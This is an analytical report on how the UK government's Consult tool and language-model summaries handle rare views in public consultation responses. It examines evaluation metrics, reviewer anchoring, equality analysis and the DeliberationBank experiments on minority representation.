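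The Incubator tried BERTopic and rejected it. According to DSIT, users often found its topics hard to understand and could not easily steer them, for example by supplying their own list. It was also hard to assign several topics to one response or to give the software context about the question. The limit on topics matters most for a respondent who welcomes safer walking in four sentences and mentions the ambulance route in a fifth. If her response can join only one cluster, it will probably be the one about walking.

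The Department for Transport removed some of these drawbacks by combining the two approaches. A language model split each response into points, an algorithm grouped the points, and in most versions a model then wrote a theme from the central points of each group. The department tested four algorithms and measured recall, the share of human analysts' themes that each one found. Recall was 81% for k-means, 64% for HDBSCAN, 62% for LDA (a method based on which words occur together), and 58% for hierarchical clustering.

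The department still chose to use language models throughout, saying that recall was more consistent and the design easier to extend. Its published figures don't show that clustering finds fewer themes. The finished tool found 75% of the themes in the department's main blind test. K-means found a higher share in another test, though the two tests may have used different data.

Clustering has its own bias towards large groups. K-means places a fixed number of cluster centres to minimise the sum of squared distances between each point and its centre. Suppose one more cluster is available in the road example. K-means could split the 700 supporters into two halves whose centres are a distance *e* apart, which reduces the sum by 700 × (*e*/2)², or 175*e*². Or it could separate the ten ambulance responses from the 250 opponents, at a distance *d*, which reduces the sum by (10 × 250/260) × *d*²,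 or about 9.6*d*². Because there are so few ambulance responses, they get their own cluster only if they differ enough in meaning from the opponents' responses that *d* is more than about 4.3 times *e*.

HDBSCAN finds dense groups above a minimum size, which the department set as a percentage of the data. At 2%, a group in the road consultation would need 20 responses, so the responses about the ambulance route could not form one. But HDBSCAN can leave those responses unassigned instead of forcing them into the nearest group. Staff can then read them, which makes a lost theme easier to notice than one a language model has merged into another.

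### What a long list or an "other" category can recover

Consult can show staff a longer list of themes from before the final condensation pass, so they can restore a point that this pass removed. They can't use the list to restore a point that the model didn't name in any batch, or one that an earlier pass had already merged. ThemeFinder's default run returns only the final themes, so a team that wants the longer list has to save it separately.

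The Scottish trial suggests that the longer list is worth keeping. When staff checked the mapping, they used the label "Other" 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Some of the staff's uses were mistakes or ways of recording negative views. But when the reviewers reread the responses, they often felt that the long list had already covered the point, and they regretted changing the original themes so much. For the Department for Work and Pensions consultation, the policy team chose its themes from a long list.

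Staff also need enough examples to see what a theme contains. The Scottish reviewers at first saw three responses per theme, and the Incubator raised this to ten after they asked for more. If ten of the 100 responses in the merged theme about access concern ambulances, three examples chosen at random would include none of those ten about 73% of the time, and ten examples would include none about 33% of the time. The tool picked examples that it rated as representative, which probably makes an unusual response even less likely to appear.

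An "other" category can catch points missing from the list of themes if the model uses it and someone reads the responses put there. Consult rarely used it in Scotland. In the Work and Pensions evaluation, only the human reviewers could choose "None of the above", and they chose it for 4.5% of responses. The Incubator for AI took this as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme. But in a consultation of 1,000 people, 4.5% would be 45 responses, which could include everyone who mentioned the ambulances.

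ThemeFinder now has a further safeguard that doesn't depend on the themes. After mapping, the model flags responses that contain specific examples, data or detailed reasoning. It could flag an ambulance driver's description of her nightly route even if no theme covers her point, but it probably wouldn't flag a resident's response that reads only "ambulances use this road".

The Department for Transport instead keeps a separate list of rare themes, which it calls "golden insights", for points that only a few people made but that could matter to the policy. Across 32 questions in its live pilots, staff ended up with 749 of these and 480 main themes. A report limited to the main themes would have left out most of the distinct points. Staff can delete rare themes during their review, and they considered some of the themes they removed too specific.

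To check the main themes, staff read a random sample of responses. The department's calculator sets the sample size by assuming that every main theme appears in at least 5% of responses. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, it recommends reading 120. A sample of that size has about a 30% chance of missing a view that 50 of the 5,000 people hold, and an 89% chance of missing one that five of them hold. If the model has also overlooked the view held by five people, staff will usually not find it by reading the sample.

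## What the British government's tests of its Consult tool measured

In 2024 and 2025, the Incubator for AI compared Consult's work with that of civil servants on several real consultations. The tests mainly measured theme mapping and provided much less evidence about whether the list of themes had left anything out. In the largest tests, the reviewers saw Consult's answers before giving their own.

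### How the F1 score works

The main measure is the F1 score, which the Incubator for AI calculates for each response and then averages. The score combines precision, the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the Incubator's example, Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, and the reviewer assigns A, B and C. The reviewer accepts both of Consult's themes, so precision is 1. Consult finds two of the reviewer's three themes, so recall is 2/3. The F1 score is therefore 0.8. For a second response, both choose B and D, so the F1 score is 1. The average for the two responses is 0.9.

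In the same example, neither Consult nor the reviewer assigns any theme to a third response, so its score is undefined. The evaluators leave such responses out because counting them as perfect agreement would inflate the tool's average. But this also means that a response can be left out because its only point is missing from the list of themes.

The score gives every theme equal weight, so if theme C is the ambulance route, missing it lowers Consult's score as much as missing a remark about cleaner air.

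### The results in order

In the first test, which the Incubator completed in November 2024, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions from a past consultation. A senior adviser, the "supervisor", supplied the answers that counted as correct. DSIT reports that Consult agreed with the supervisor on 62% of themes, while the two advisers agreed with the supervisor on 70% to 73%. The advisers agreed with each other 62% of the time. DSIT concluded that Consult did worse than one adviser and about as well as the other, although both had higher scores. The measure gave no credit for partial matches, so the tool and the advisers all scored lower than they would have on an F1 measure.

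Consult did better on simpler judgements. It agreed with the supervisor about 95% of the time on whether a response answered the question, and about 85% of the time on whether it supported the proposal. The advisers agreed with the supervisor about as often. When Consult differed from people on relevance, it tended to keep responses that they would have discarded. Keeping an irrelevant response adds a little reading time, which is safer than discarding a relevant one that nobody may then read.

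DSIT also describes a test of theme generation, in which the Incubator created synthetic responses from invented personas so that it knew which themes the responses contained. DSIT says that the list of themes Consult generated represented those themes well and that spelling and grammar mistakes did not affect it. DSIT gives no figures, including for rare themes. Real respondents are also probably less predictable than invented ones.

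The first live test, in early 2025, used the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Six specialists divided more than 2,000 responses between them and checked the themes Consult had assigned to each. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and Consult's mean F1 score against the specialists was 0.76. Because only one person checked each response, the Incubator for AI took its human benchmark from an earlier, unpublished evaluation, in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, slightly higher than Consult's score.

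The next test used a call for evidence on the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, and all but 1,769 of them came through campaigns. Two groups of reviewers checked Consult's mapping. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

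According to the same announcement, Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Those figures are not comparable, because Consult could match either of two groups and each group could match only one. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* page gives a fairer figure. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses, which is still higher than 55% but by a much smaller margin.

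The largest test used the Department for Work and Pensions' 2025 consultation on disability benefits. 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to its 17 questions. In the first phase, two people independently checked Consult's mapping of 1,000 answers per question, and scored 0.710 against each other. In the second phase, one person checked each of up to 5,000 answers per question, and Consult scored 0.816 against the reviewers.

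| Test | Consult against reviewers (F1) | Identical themes | Reviewers against each other (F1) | Identical themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 60% | 0.81 (earlier evaluation) | 62% (earlier evaluation) |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 64% to 69% | 0.74 | 55% |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 73% | 0.710 | 65% |

### How little a rare theme can change the score

An error that affects few responses barely changes the average over all of them. If 1% of the scored responses express a theme and Consult misses it every time, the F1 score of each of those responses falls by at most 1 and the others stay the same, so the mean falls by at most 0.01.

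In the road example, ten of the 1,000 responses mention only the ambulance route. If Consult missed all ten, a mean score of 0.82 would fall to 0.81. If each of the ten also raised a second theme that Consult found, their scores would fall only from 1 to 0.67, and the mean would fall by about 0.003. The Scottish score had a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.77, so missing a theme of this size entirely would change the score by no more than the sampling error.

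Those figures cover only themes on the list. If a theme isn't on it, neither Consult nor the reviewer can assign it, so its absence may not lower the score. The pensions test partly checked for this with the label "None of the above", which about 3,200 answers (4.5%) received in the second phase. The number of answers that make a point not on the list may be higher, because a reviewer who has already ticked "cost of living" for a long answer may not also record that its last sentence fits none of the themes.

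The Incubator also compared how Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes, because it expects policy staff to care more about the order than about exact counts. In the pensions test, themes moved by half a place on average, and only four of 140 moved more than two places. The 5% threshold would have excluded a point that 199 people made in reply to a question with 4,000 answers. The Scottish comparison had no such threshold, and in four of its six questions, a single theme moved by four or five places.

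The Water Commission's published summary used an even stricter cutoff. For one open question with 361 responses, it listed only the top five themes, from nationalisation (19% of responses) to regulation and accountability (9%). The five percentages add up to 65%, so at least about a third of respondents raised none of the listed themes. A reader of that list would not learn what those people said, however well Consult had mapped their answers.

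### Which themes Consult missed in Scotland

Recall for each theme is a better test for rare views. It is the share of the responses reviewers finally placed under a theme that Consult had already found. The Incubator did not report this, but for one Scottish question it published Consult's count for each theme and the number of times reviewers added or removed that theme, and recall can be calculated from those figures. Consult assigned theme J to six responses. Reviewers removed it from one and added it to five others, so Consult had found five of the final ten.

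| Theme | Responses after review | Found by Consult | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 329 | 259 | 79% |
| A | 250 | 234 | 94% |
| C | 142 | 107 | 75% |
| E | 74 | 57 | 77% |
| F | 71 | 42 | 59% |
| D | 62 | 48 | 77% |
| G | 57 | 36 | 63% |
| I | 21 | 13 | 62% |
| H | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| J | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Recall was 81% across the five most common themes and 70% across the five least common. The pattern is uneven, since Consult found almost all the responses in theme H, and the smallest themes have too few responses to support a firm conclusion. But the Incubator thought the tool had done particularly well on this question. The Incubator already has the data to do the same calculation for every question in every test, which would be far more informative about rare views than the mean F1 score.

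Expert review also changed which theme ranked first. Consult put theme A first, with 318 responses to theme B's 277, but after review B led by 329 to 250. The same three themes stayed at the top, as the Incubator says, but their order changed. DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) called the results of the Scottish test "nearly identical" to those after expert review. That fairly describes most of the ranking, but an official relying on Consult's unreviewed results would have been wrong about the most common reason people gave in response to this question.

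Points outside the list are harder to trace. Reviewers used the label "Other" far more often than Consult did, adding it to 14% of the Scottish responses. In about a third of those cases, they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given" because they had found a reason that was not on the list. Staff who relied on Consult's labels would have had little cause to reread those responses.

The reviewers later said that the long list had covered most of these points, which suggests that the model found many of them at first. Those points then dropped out when the tool condensed the list or when staff edited the result. Keeping more of the long list would reduce that loss, but the mapping step would still need to recognise points that no theme covers, which Consult rarely did in this test.

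### Reviewers saw Consult's answers first

In the Scottish and pensions tests, reviewers saw each response beside a list of themes with Consult's choices already ticked, and changed the ticks if they disagreed. The water reviewers also worked from the tool's suggestions. People in this position may accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Missing themes are especially easy to overlook, because the reviewer has to think of them while looking at a set of ticks that seems complete.

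Anchoring makes two reviewers agree more with each other, since both start from the themes Consult ticked, but it increases each reviewer's agreement with Consult even more. In an invented example, two reviewers working from scratch would give identical themes to 50% of responses, and each would match Consult on only 40%, so the tool agrees with people less often than they agree with each other. Both reviewers then see Consult's labels, and each accepts them without thinking on a random 40% of responses.

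Each reviewer now matches Consult on 40% of responses by default and on 40% of the remaining 60% by their own judgement, which comes to 64%. The two reviewers match each other in three situations:

- both accept Consult's labels without thinking (16%)
- one does so, and the other reaches the same labels independently (19%)
- both work from scratch and agree (18%)

That adds up to 53%. The weaker tool now appears to beat the human benchmark by 11 points.

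These results resemble the Water Commission's 64% to 69% and 55%. Either anchoring or a tool that was good at the task could have produced the Commission's figures, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

In roughly nine out of ten cases where the two groups of reviewers agreed on the water responses, both had kept Consult's themes. One group kept the themes for 64% of responses, the other for 69%, and at least one of them for 83%. Both therefore kept them for about 50%, and the groups agreed with each other on 55%. Both groups changed the themes for the remaining 17%, but they made the same change for only about 5% of all responses. This may be partly because Consult gets easy responses right and people disagree about hard ones.

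In the 2024 test, the advisers seem to have labelled the responses from scratch, since their mistakes included skipping responses and entering labels in the wrong place. This is the only test in which Consult scored lower than both of the people it was directly compared with. The difference between this test and the others is what we would expect from anchoring, but it is only suggestive because the Incubator has since changed the tool and used a different measure.

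The speed of the checks is another reason for caution. The median review took 19 seconds in the pensions test and 23 seconds in the Scottish one. Pensions answers that took 10 to 20 seconds to review averaged 33 words. At 240 words a minute, an answer of that length takes about eight seconds to read, which leaves two to twelve seconds to compare it with every theme on the list.

However, reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498 in the second phase of the pensions test, and added 1,671 and removed 763 in Scotland. The Incubator infers that people were more inclined than Consult to include a theme. By the reviewers' count, the tool left out themes more often than it wrongly included them, and the reviewers may have missed some omissions themselves.

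### The pensions benchmark came from an earlier phase

Policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between the two phases, which also weakens the comparison between 0.816 and 0.710. If their changes made the list of themes clearer, two reviewers would probably have agreed more often in the second phase too. But only one person checked each answer in that phase, so there is no human benchmark for the revised list. The gap of 0.106 may reflect the tool's quality, a clearer list, or both.

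An annex to the evaluation shows how much scores can change between phases. The Incubator tested Consult on answers to three questions from a third-party website's campaign about the same reforms. One was what losing PIP, a disability benefit, would mean for the respondent or someone they cared for. On this question, Consult scored about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other in the first phase, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 against each other. It scored about 0.86 in the second phase.

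The Incubator concluded that Consult matches human agreement and may surpass it. The first-phase scores support rough parity, with Consult marginally less consistent than people. Only a comparison across phases suggests that Consult did better. Its later score of 0.86 is almost twice the first-phase human score of 0.48, and the main findings compare 0.816 with 0.710 in the same way. The Incubator does not explain why Consult's score almost doubled between phases.

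In the first phase, two people who read the same answers and started from the same ticks scored, on average, less than half the maximum for agreement. If answers about losing a benefit are this hard to classify, the count for any one theme depends heavily on who or what classified them.

According to another annex, the department had to generate its themes before the consultation closed, so late responses could have raised points that the themes did not cover. After the consultation closed, one reviewer checked Consult's mapping of 200 answers to each question. The mean F1 score in this "Dip Test" was 0.849, which the Incubator took as evidence that the themes still suited the full set of responses.

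That is reassuring about common themes. But as with the main score, a new point that few people raised would hardly affect the result. A random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing a view held by 1% of respondents, and a 67% chance of missing one held by 0.2%. The annex does not report the rate of "None of the above" among late responses, which would be a more direct test.

### Whether disabled respondents fared worse

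The pensions evaluation was the first on a live consultation to include an equality analysis. The consultation asked respondents whether they considered themselves to have a health condition or disability, and the Incubator compared three measures across the possible answers.

| Health condition or disability | Answers whose themes reviewers changed | Mean F1 | "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
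| Yes | 27.0% | 0.819 | 4.41% |
| No | 27.6% | 0.815 | 4.39% |
| Prefer not to say | 25.8% | 0.808 | 5.80% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first two measures overlap across all three groups. For "None of the above", a chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.00007, so the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The Incubator considered them too small to matter because Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two categories are associated, was 0.02. A "small" effect conventionally starts at 0.1. The Incubator concluded that there was no evidence of bias.

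That conclusion is sound for the comparison between "Yes" and "No", because reviewers found points outside the list at almost the same rate in both groups. But the widths of the confidence intervals imply that disabled people, who answered "Yes", wrote about five times as many of the tested answers as people who answered "No". A list built from all the responses will naturally reflect the largest group. In a consultation on road closures or school hours, disabled people might write only a tenth of the responses, and this test did not measure how well a list would cover their points in that case.

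Cramér's V is also poor at detecting problems that affect small groups, because it depends on group size as well as the difference between groups. Suppose that a group makes up 5% of respondents and reviewers mark 13.2% of its answers "None of the above", three times the 4.4% for everyone else. V would be about 0.09, still below the threshold for a small effect. In the actual test, people who preferred not to say had a rate about 30% higher than the other groups. The difference was only 1.4 percentage points, but it was large enough to justify reading those answers.

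The analysis treated disability as a single yes-or-no category. It did not compare people with different conditions, or people writing in a second language with other respondents. It also could not show whether the tool kept an unusual point from a disabled respondent, because average scores can be equal across groups even if the tool loses rare points from all of them.

### The case for using Consult

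The government's case for Consult rests partly on the errors people make without it. In the 2024 test, the advisers made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, or almost 2.5%. They skipped some responses wholly or partly, put labels in the wrong place or misapplied the method. Consult made no errors of this kind. At the advisers' rate, a consultation with 1,000 responses would have about 25 such errors. Skipping a response loses the point it made, as a bad theme does.

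Consult also builds its list of themes from every available response, whereas human teams often use a sample. The Scottish reviewers thought Consult reduced bias because the themes came from the responses rather than from what staff expected or hoped to find. One reviewer said that results become less consistent when many people bring their own preconceptions. This advantage shrinks when officials edit the list heavily, and a consistent tool can still miss the same view every time.

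In the 2024 test, Consult did in three minutes work that took people six hours and, according to DSIT, cost one four-hundredth as much. For the water consultation, the tool took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The Incubator for AI says that analysing a single consultation manually can take months and cost up to £100,000. The government hopes to save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million in staff costs.

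The £240 excludes most of the human work. At the median speeds in the other tests, 22 hours is enough to check roughly 4,000 answers, a small fraction of what the Commission received. Staff also need time to agree the list of themes. In Scotland this took repeated rounds with the Incubator's engineers, and staff found it so demanding that the evaluators judged the process unsustainable for future consultations. Staff also said that Consult left them more time to think about what the findings meant.

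Some teams used Consult for only some of the responses they received. The Water Commission used it for answers to its questionnaire, while policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. This was reasonable because those submissions contained a lot of technical evidence. But only the long submissions were guaranteed an expert reader, so an expert might never see an unusual point that a resident made in the questionnaire.

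DSIT used ThemeFinder on 800 responses about its digital inclusion plan, which aims to help people get online. The Incubator's evaluation found that staff trusted the mapping and identified the main themes faster, but still had to read every response to write the report. The UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* page says so too, and adds that the published summary does not reflect every point made.

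Members of the public have been fairly supportive of Consult. For its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), the innovation charity Nesta brought together 144 people, broadly reflective of the UK population, in 18 small groups to learn about and discuss the tool. Afterwards, 67% agreed that it would benefit the consultation process, and 45% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, while 29% thought the opposite. When participants chose up to three safeguards, 85% picked human oversight. They wanted staff to check a larger share of responses for more important decisions.

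Many participants doubted that the tool could handle emotional language, regional slang or sarcasm. The Incubator replied that it tests Consult across a wide range of consultations to make sure it can. But neither the Scottish nor the pensions evaluation gives separate results for such responses, so the published scores do not show how well the tool handles them.

### Where Consult stands in late 2026

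Use of Consult has grown faster than the published evidence about it. During its pilot, it has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the UK government's roadmap for digital services. In July 2026, DSIT opened a waiting list because demand exceeded capacity. The rollout planned for 2027 would extend the tool to all central departments, subject to further testing.

By July 2026, the Incubator had listed four evaluations of Consult or ThemeFinder on particular consultations, the latest from September 2025. Nesta recommends reassessing performance and risks if the Incubator changes the underlying model. The Incubator says it keeps testing other models and can switch when one serves the public better. The system that departments receive in 2027 may therefore differ from the one that scored 0.816 in the summer of 2025.

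## Experiments on summaries written directly by a language model

Officials can also skip the list of themes, give a language model all the responses and ask for a prose summary. This takes minutes but leaves staff with no list to edit or counts to check. A single step determines which points appear and how much space each gets.

The largest experiment on such summaries, DeliberationBank, found that they represent unusual opinions somewhat less well than common ones. The gap appeared for every model tested. Its size is uncertain, because the researchers measured it with an automated judge that agrees only moderately with people.

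### Earlier tests on reviews, tweets and news

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, compared the mix of views in a summary with the mix in its sources. They divided the source texts into groups, such as positive and negative reviews, and estimated how much of the summary came from each group. Their Binary Unfair Rate is the percentage of summaries in which at least one group gets less than 80% of its share of the source text. A second measure, the Unfair Error Rate, averages the shortfalls over all *r* groups:

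Unfair Error Rate = (1/*r*) × the sum of max(0, source share − summary share)

The six-sentence summary of the road consultation gives supporters 67% of its space instead of 70%, opponents 33% instead of 25%, and the other two views nothing instead of 4% and 1%. It counts as unfair on the first measure because two views get no space. Its score on the second measure is (3.3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4, or about 2 percentage points, which looks minor.

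About 75% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair on the first measure. The test is strict because each summary drew on only eight reviews with up to five different star ratings, and falling short on one rating was enough to fail. Across three ways of matching summaries to sources, 92% to 95% of the human-written summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, compared with 68% to 93% of GPT-3.5's.

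Strict proportionality is also a problem when many people say the same thing. If most of the 700 supporters give the same two reasons, a proportional summary has to repeat or pad out those reasons. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore asked how many source texts each sentence covers, so that one sentence about safer walking can cover hundreds of responses. This is the basis of Equal Coverage, the measure of fairness between groups applied earlier to disabled respondents in the road example.

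A further measure, Coverage Parity, assesses many summaries together. For each group, it averages across all the summaries how far the coverage of that group's texts lies above or below the overall average. It then averages the sizes of those differences over the groups. Suppose a department summarises 20 consultations. A tool that covers opponents too little every time gets a poor score, while one that covers opponents too little in ten and supporters too little in the other ten scores close to the perfect score of zero. Coverage Parity can therefore detect a consistent bias, but a good score does not show that the summary of any one consultation is balanced.

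Li and colleagues tested 13 models on sets of 4 to 30 texts. When summarising Amazon reviews, almost all the models gave extra coverage to whichever sentiment was more common. When most reviews were negative, Llama 2 70B covered negative reviews too much and positive ones too little, and when most were positive, it did the reverse. All the models favoured left-leaning tweets, but most favoured right-leaning news articles.

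Results from newer models are mixed on whether better models are fairer. *When Bigger Isn't Better* compared 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on political news, and the medium-sized ones were generally fairer than the largest. The models consistently gave too little space to centrist articles and too much to partisan ones. If the same happened in a consultation, summaries would give too little space to respondents with conditional views, such as those who would accept a road closure if ambulances could still get through.

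In contrast, Aghaebe and colleagues found that GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen-14B could produce reasonable summaries of conflicting film reviews, while the same method worked far less well with some smaller or differently trained models. A department can't tell from a model's size how it will treat disagreement. These tests also used short inputs, with at most 5,000 words of news per summary in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, whereas a consultation can be hundreds of times longer.

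### How DeliberationBank works

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings from 7,500 Americans. Five of its ten questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000. Unlike the respondents to a consultation, the people recruited resembled the US population.

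Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries from samples of different sizes. The prompt asked for "an overall summary of the comments" and told the model to use percentages instead of numbers of people. It didn't ask for minority views, so the experiment shows what a model produces from a plain request.

Six new participants judged each summary, for a total of 4,500 judgments. Each participant first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with another summary of opinions on the same question.

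The raters did not read the opinions behind the summary, so they could judge whether it sounded balanced, but not whether a figure such as "60% of participants" was correct. Their ratings don't measure support or proportionality. The raters' own opinions were not part of the input, so if a rater's view was missing from the summary, the model might have dropped it, or nobody in the sample might have expressed it.

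### A judge trained on people's ratings

Measuring coverage requires comparing each summary with every opinion that went into it. The researchers wanted to do this for 18 models, ten questions, 11 sample sizes and three summaries of each sample, which comes to almost 700,000 comparisons. They therefore trained a model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how people would rate a summary.

DeliberationJudge is based on DeBERTa, a small language model that analyses text but does not write it. It takes the question, one person's opinion and the summary as input, and outputs four scores from 0 to 1, for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and policy approval. The researchers trained it on 3,600 of the human judgments and kept 900 for testing. To fit ratings and comparisons on one scale, they converted a rating of 1 to 0.25 and a rating of 5 to 0.75, so one point on the raters' scale equals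 0.125 on the judge's.

DeliberationJudge takes about 0.03 seconds per comparison, while most general-purpose models take more than eight seconds. Running all the comparisons one after another would take about six hours with DeliberationJudge and more than two months with a typical general-purpose model.

DeliberationJudge is also more accurate. Across the four scores, its correlation with people's ratings was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement). Part of this advantage comes from training, since the general-purpose models had been given no rated examples. When GPT-5 was given five, its rank correlation with people's ratings of representativeness was 0.37, compared with 0.47 for DeliberationJudge.

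Even so, a correlation of 0.48 means the judge's scores explain only about 23% of the variation in people's ratings. It is hard to say how much better any judge could do. Each rater judged the summary against a different opinion, so the data do not show how closely two people would agree about the same opinion and summary.

The judge is much less reliable on topics outside its training. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its rank correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. A council should therefore test it against local people's ratings before relying on it to check a summary about, for example, a road closure. The judge's success may also depend on details of the training, because a larger version of DeBERTa trained on the same data had a correlation of only 0.16 for representativeness,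 compared with 0.50 for the smaller one.

A general-purpose model can judge summaries on any topic, but its ratings depend on how the prompt defines a good summary. *WARP* (2026), a paper on answering questions about what a community thinks, includes a prompt that counts an answer as less fair if it covers only the majority view, "even if that majority is large". A judge with this prompt should rate a summary that spends half its length on the ambulance route above one that omits the route, while a judge with a prompt about proportionality should do the opposite.

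### How the 18 models compared

DeliberationJudge gave the models similar scores. GPT-5 mini had the highest average over the four scores, 0.622, and Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest, 0.550. This difference corresponds to about 0.6 of a point on the raters' five-point scale. Eleven of the 18 models scored higher on two-sided questions than on open-ended ones.

Surprisingly, Qwen3-1.7B, another very small model, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Summarising short opinions may be easy enough for small models to do well, or the judge may miss differences that people would notice.

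The researchers compared the judge's ranking of the five models that people had rated with people's own ranking. On representativeness, the rank correlation was 0.60. A random ordering of five models would correlate at least that well about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the judge can identify which model represents people best.

### How much lower minority opinions scored

To test how well summaries represent minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who answered "yes" formed the minority, and those who answered "no" or "I'm not sure" formed the comparison group. Each model summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question, and DeliberationJudge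 scored how well the summary represented each opinion.

The researchers identified a second kind of minority, statistical outliers, by finding opinions whose embeddings were unlike the rest. As a control, they drew random groups of the same size. They also ran the outlier test on all ten original questions, using 300 opinions per question.

| Group | Questions | Gap in representativeness | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
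|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.6 |
| Self-described minority | AI | About 0.02 | About 0.2 |
| Outliers | Tariffs and AI | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| Random groups | Tariffs and AI | 0.001 to 0.002 | About 0.01 |
| Outliers | All ten | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| Random groups | All ten | 0.001 | About 0.01 |

The self-described minority and the outliers overlapped by less than 10%, so a change that helps one group may do nothing for the other.

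At worst, being in the minority on tariffs lowered a person's representativeness score by 0.08, about as much as replacing one of the best models with one of the weakest. The overall scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.07, but those scores average four qualities, including neutrality, on which the models hardly differed. On each of the other three, the spread between models was 0.05 to 0.1.

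An average gap can also hide very different outcomes. On the raters' scale, 4 means "mostly represented" and 1 means "not represented". A gap of 0.6 could mean that the summary represented the views of everyone in the minority a little less fully, or that one in five of them fell from 4 to 1 while the others' ratings stayed the same. A council would want to know which had happened, because in the second case the summary has left out some people's views entirely.

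The researchers attribute the larger gap on tariffs to the small number of people who described themselves as a minority on that question. This is plausible, but two questions are too few to confirm it. The questions also differ in form, since the tariff question has two sides and the AI question is open-ended.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers have since replaced the models in the study with stronger ones. Greater ability alone may not close the gap, because in the ten-question test the gap varied only from 0.031 to 0.040 between models of very different sizes. But those results can't show how the newer models behave, especially if a prompt asks for rare views.

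### Whether the judge underrates unusual opinions

The random groups show that the gap doesn't arise just from comparing a small group with a large one. A judge with a correlation of 0.48 can still detect a small average difference between groups, because its random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions. Errors that consistently lower the scores of unusual opinions would not cancel out, and the random groups can't reveal them because each contains about the same proportion of unusual opinions as the rest.

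DeliberationJudge may make such errors because its training data included few examples of any particular unusual opinion. It may also rely partly on shared wording. Suppose a respondent writes, "My dad's on oxygen and the crew always comes down our road," and the summary says that the closure would delay ambulances. Most people would see that the summary includes the respondent's point, but a judge that relies on shared wording might not.

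The outlier test is especially vulnerable to this problem. An opinion whose embedding is unlike the others will usually also be unlike a summary of them, so the low scores may result partly from how the researchers chose the outliers. Some outliers may also be off topic or impossible to understand, and a good summary would leave those out.

The test of self-described minorities avoids this circularity because participants classified themselves. It could still be biased if people who feel outnumbered tend to distrust any summary and rate it harshly. The judge was trained on people's ratings, so it may have learned to give low scores to the kinds of opinion those people hold.

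The judge could also make the gap look smaller than it is. A model that predicts ratings imperfectly tends to keep its predictions close to the average. If a summary ignores an unusual opinion completely, a person might give it the lowest rating, while the judge predicts a rating nearer the middle.

Using the 900 test judgments, researchers could sort the raters' opinions by how unusual they are and check whether DeliberationJudge scores the unusual ones lower than the raters did. They could also ask people to read a sample of minority opinions from the main test and mark whether the summary contains each point.

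Li and colleagues provide some independent support for the direction of the gap. They also found that models favoured the dominant view, using a different automated method that checks whether a source text implies a sentence in the summary. However, this method could also miss a point that the summary makes in very different words, and their results provide no evidence about the size of the gap in DeliberationBank.

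### The order of the responses

The first version of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* stated in its abstract that the order of the opinions could bias summaries. The current version tests this directly and finds no meaningful effect. On both tariffs and AI, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B summarised the first 500 opinions and then all 1,000. The researchers averaged the representativeness scores over every 20 neighbouring positions in the list. The averages fluctuated but did not consistently rise or fall from the beginning of the list to the end.

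The original claim remains in the introduction to the current version, and Stanford University's page for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* still shows the old abstract. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper on using AI to support public deliberation, also cites the study as evidence of "sensitivity to input ordering", although Pei and Pentland co-wrote the study.

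The newer result agrees with *When Bigger Isn't Better*, which tried four orders of news articles and found no significant effect on quality or fairness. Neither finding rules out an effect on a single rare view. Suppose a summary includes one unusual opinion only when it comes early in the list, and this raises the opinion's score from 0.25 to 0.75. The average for its block of 20 would rise by only 0.025, which could easily go unnoticed among other fluctuations.

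Both tests also gave the model all the texts at once, so they don't show how order affects tools that work in batches, such as Consult.

### Why scores level off at about 100 opinions
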